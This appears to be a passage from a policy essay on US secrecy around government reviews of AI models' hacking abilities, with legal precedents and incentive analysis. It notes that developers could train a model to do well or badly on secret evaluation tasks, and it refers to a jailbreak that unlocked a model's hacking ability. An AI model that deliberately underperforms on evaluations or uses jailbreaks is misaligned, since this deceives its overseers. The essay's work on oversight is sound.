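Officials have also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June, citing unnamed people, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop while agencies carried out the June executive order. Nobody has published the instruction itself. But the halt is well supported, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI still wasn't publishing in November. By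 then the framework had been complete for three months, so at least part of the reason for the supposedly temporary pause no longer applied.

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the reviews. It sued on 1 September, and its *Complaint* (2026) says it isn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds. The first batch of records was 132 pages from the White House science office. Officials had blacked out nearly everything, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

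On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records that matched a narrower version of the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to supply. The records include the seven-page framework and a draft executive order from May. The government cites the draft as the record of its legal authority and withholds it as privileged advice. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

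The other 28 records are messages to AI laboratories naming "trusted partners" whom officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, and this timing supports the view that officials approved OpenAI's customers. The latest is from 17 September, so officials were apparently still clearing customers long after the June disputes, though public accounts of later launches hardly mention the practice. The index doesn't list the models that the messages concerned.

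The government's main ground for withholding the framework is national security, an exemption that covers only classified information. But in August a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that calling something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Officials may have classified the text later, which federal rules allow under certain conditions, or the text may repeat a classified threshold. If it does, they could black out the threshold and release the rest. They say they can't release any part separately, and a judge could check this by reading seven pages.

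### What secrecy can protect

The best argument for secrecy applies to the exact tasks the government uses to measure hacking ability. Publishing them would give attackers a list of techniques worth trying, and would let developers train a model to do well or badly on those tasks without changing its other abilities. The tasks might also reveal which flaws American intelligence agencies know about and use. A columnist at Semafor thinks the reviews mainly give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private.

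This argument doesn't justify hiding the legal authority for a review, since knowing it wouldn't help a hacker break into anything. It also hardly justifies hiding that a review took place or how long it lasted. If a company doesn't want competitors to know about an unreleased model, officials can wait until launch day to confirm that they reviewed it.

The standard is slightly harder to disclose, because a developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it. De Mooy points out that the government has dealt with this problem in export rules for decades. It published the encryption strength or computing speed at which controls began, and kept its methods of assessment classified. It could similarly say that it reviews models able to take over a defended company network without help, and keep the test network secret.

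Britain's AISI has shown that a government can also publish results safely. It announced how often GPT-6.2 Astra took over its Zero Energy range without sharing the range itself. Officials would sometimes need to withhold a detail, such as a model's ability to break into a particular make of hospital equipment through a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. They could still announce that they had restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and publish the detail after the flaw was fixed.

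### A wind farm near a Navy range

Even in a national security case, the government may have to show a company part of its evidence. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, told Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had answered officials' questions, but the officials had not told it what evidence they were relying on.

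In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. The government could keep classified evidence secret, but it owed Ralls notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to answer that evidence. Ralls's earlier meetings with officials were not enough, because it couldn't answer concerns it hadn't been told about. Congress had barred judicial review of the president's decision itself, but the court held that it could still review whether the procedure was fair. The parties settled in 2015, so we don't know whether Ralls's answers would have changed the result.

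*Ralls* would help a developer in Anthropic's position, because it rests on the Constitution and the exemption for export controls probably doesn't block constitutional claims. Officials would have to give the developer any unclassified analysis of the jailbreak and consider its reply, though in an emergency they could probably do this after the order took effect.

But Ralls already owned the wind farms, and the president made it sell them. A developer under an export order still owns its model, and a company waiting to launch may have no property right at stake. The ruling also does very little for a company if officials classify all the important evidence.

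### Checking evidence the company can't see

Courts and governments have several ways to test classified evidence without publishing it. The simplest is for officials to write an unclassified summary. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury Department* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that before the Treasury relied on secret evidence against an Oregon charity accused of supporting terrorists, it should have considered giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The court still upheld the Treasury's action because it thought the charity would have lost anyway.

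A summary of secret evidence is useful if it contains something the developer can check. "A hostile service may obtain the model" gives the developer nothing to check. If officials instead wrote that a named customer had passed its access to a Chinese company in May, the developer could search its own records for that customer's activity. But the developer still can't verify that the summary is accurate or complete, because officials wrote it and chose what to leave out.

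A lawyer with a security clearance can read the original evidence and notice omissions. She can check whether the evidence supports the officials' conclusion and whether they ignored evidence against it. But she can't repeat the secrets to her client, so she may not realise that a log entry officials found suspicious records a routine software update. Clearing one of the company's engineers as well would largely fix this, but the government decides who gets a clearance.

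Britain instead appoints special advocates, lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. After reading it, an advocate normally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. In a 2009 case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords ruled that each suspect had to be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A special advocate can test the government's reasoning about as well as a cleared lawyer can, but usually knows less about the company and its model.

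A judge can also read the evidence alone to confirm that a document exists, that officials had it before they acted, and that it contains what they claim. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows why this is worth doing. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft wanted the accident report, and the Air Force said that releasing it would expose secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this claim even though no judge had read the report. When a victim's daughter found a declassified copy about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case, because officials could have believed in 1953 that the report was sensitive. But a judge reading a report in private wouldn't learn whether a hacking test was sound, because nobody would be there to point out the mistakes.

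The best check on technical claims is to have a panel of independent experts with security clearances rerun the test. In June 2026 such a panel could have tried the jailbreak on Fable 5, given the same tasks to other public models, and reported only whether the results matched the officials' account, without revealing the tasks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and that its results had little influence. The government may therefore already have a useful second opinion.

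A technical panel can't check an informant's report that a Chinese group used Mythos by running a test. It could compare the report with Anthropic's access records, but a careful spy would look like an ordinary customer in them. A reviewer should therefore send the technical claims to the panel and the intelligence to a security-cleared lawyer or special advocate. Neither can establish what a foreign intelligence service will do next year, but they can stop officials from presenting a guess about it as a fact supported by secret evidence.

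### Who gains from a prediction

Nearly everyone who knows enough to predict what a model will do has a stake in the release decision. Most have reasons to overstate the harm and reasons to understate it.

| Who makes the prediction | Why they might exaggerate the danger | Why they might play it down |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | To advertise a powerful product, or to win rules that small rivals can't afford | To sell the model |
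| A rival | To delay a competitor | Officials may restrict its own model next |
| An investor | It also owns part of a competitor | To protect the value of its shares |
| An agency that uses the model | To keep early access to itself, or to put pressure on a supplier | It wants the model quickly |
| A safety group | To attract donations and attention | To stay on good terms with a laboratory that gives it access |
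| A paid auditor | To sell more audits | To keep the client |
| The reviewer | To avoid blame for an attack | To please a president who wants fast releases |

One organisation can have several of these interests at once. Amazon, whose report led to the June order, had invested in Anthropic but also develops competing models. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, also spies on foreign computer networks, so it could benefit from a long period of exclusive access to a model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for this reason.

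Disputes over contracts and authority can also affect what officials say about risk. The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models* traces the Pentagon's warnings about Anthropic to a failed $200 million contract. In the dispute over CAISI, Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, while OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's role. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's staff attended meetings on the framework where participants discussed open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run those models, so it benefits from their reported exemption, though its attendance doesn't prove that it caused it.

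### How much to discount an interested witness

A witness with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Amazon's jailbreak, for example, worked, and Anthropic never denied it. A reviewer should ask how likely the witness would be to make the same claim if it were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer thinks a new jailbreak has a 30% chance of unlocking a model's full hacking ability and a 70% chance of being minor.

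| What the reviewer hears | Chance of hearing it if the jailbreak is serious | Chance of hearing it if it is minor | Reviewer's new estimate that it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral laboratory says it is serious | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| A rival says it is serious | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| The developer admits it is serious | 50% | 2% | 91% |
| The developer says it is minor | 50% | 98% | 18% |

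For the rival, the reviewer multiplies 0.3 by 0.95 to get 0.285, and 0.7 by 0.6 to get 0.42. The new estimate is 0.285 divided by their sum, or 40%. The rival's report raises the estimate only a little because the rival would often have said the same about a minor flaw. Although the developer hides half of its serious problems, its admission is the strongest evidence in the table because it would almost never admit to a serious problem that didn't exist.

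If the neutral laboratory then repeats the rival's test and gets the same result, the estimate rises from 40% to 86%. If it gets a different result, the estimate falls to 7%. Both figures assume that the two teams don't make the same mistakes. In this example, having a disinterested team repeat the test once is far more useful than arguing about the rival's motives.

### Which remedies work

Disclosure of interests is the easiest remedy, and reviewers should require it from everyone who submits a prediction, including other agencies. But it doesn't remove the bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't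 discount the advice enough. A reviewer who reads a disclosure should therefore seek other evidence rather than guess how much to discount the prediction.

Changing who pays a witness can work better. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal levels as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the September accord, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. A lenient AI auditor probably has even more room to please a client,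 because judging a frontier model is harder than measuring smoke.

The best way to check a claim that a test can settle is to have a second team repeat the test. That team needs the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the exact prompts, and ideally it shouldn't know what the first team found. AISI is an obvious second team for American reviews. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic's published reports on their summer models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. The second team should also build its own test where it can, to avoid repeating the first team's mistakes. If CAISI had borrowed the Zero Energy range, for example, it would have copied AISI's setup error.

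When a test can't settle the matter, a reviewer can have both sides argue it. She should first ask each side to write down which findings would change its mind. Before the June order, for example, officials and Anthropic could have chosen ten hacking tasks and agreed on how many the jailbroken Fable 5 would have to complete that other public models could not for the jailbreak to count as serious. Adversarial argument exposes weak assumptions well, but the side with more money can hire better experts, and the public may have nobody to speak for it. The process also works badly if only one side can see the evidence.

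Finally, reviewers could keep a public record of each forecaster's past predictions, scored as described earlier. A safety group that wrongly predicts disaster after every launch would lose credibility, as would a developer whose "minor" jailbreaks keep turning out to be serious. The record should include officials' predictions too, but the ban on publishing CAISI's assessments prevents this. The ban also keeps CAISI from earning the trust it would need to be believed in an emergency.

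Officials could file even classified forecasts with an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, on the day they make them. Each forecast would give the probability that the harm will occur by a certain date. The inspector general could publish scores for the forecasts' accuracy once a year, and the forecasts themselves when they were no longer sensitive. The scores would cover forecasts about models that officials allowed and the many smaller predictions, such as how soon a competitor would release something similar, but they wouldn't show whether a refusal prevented an attack.
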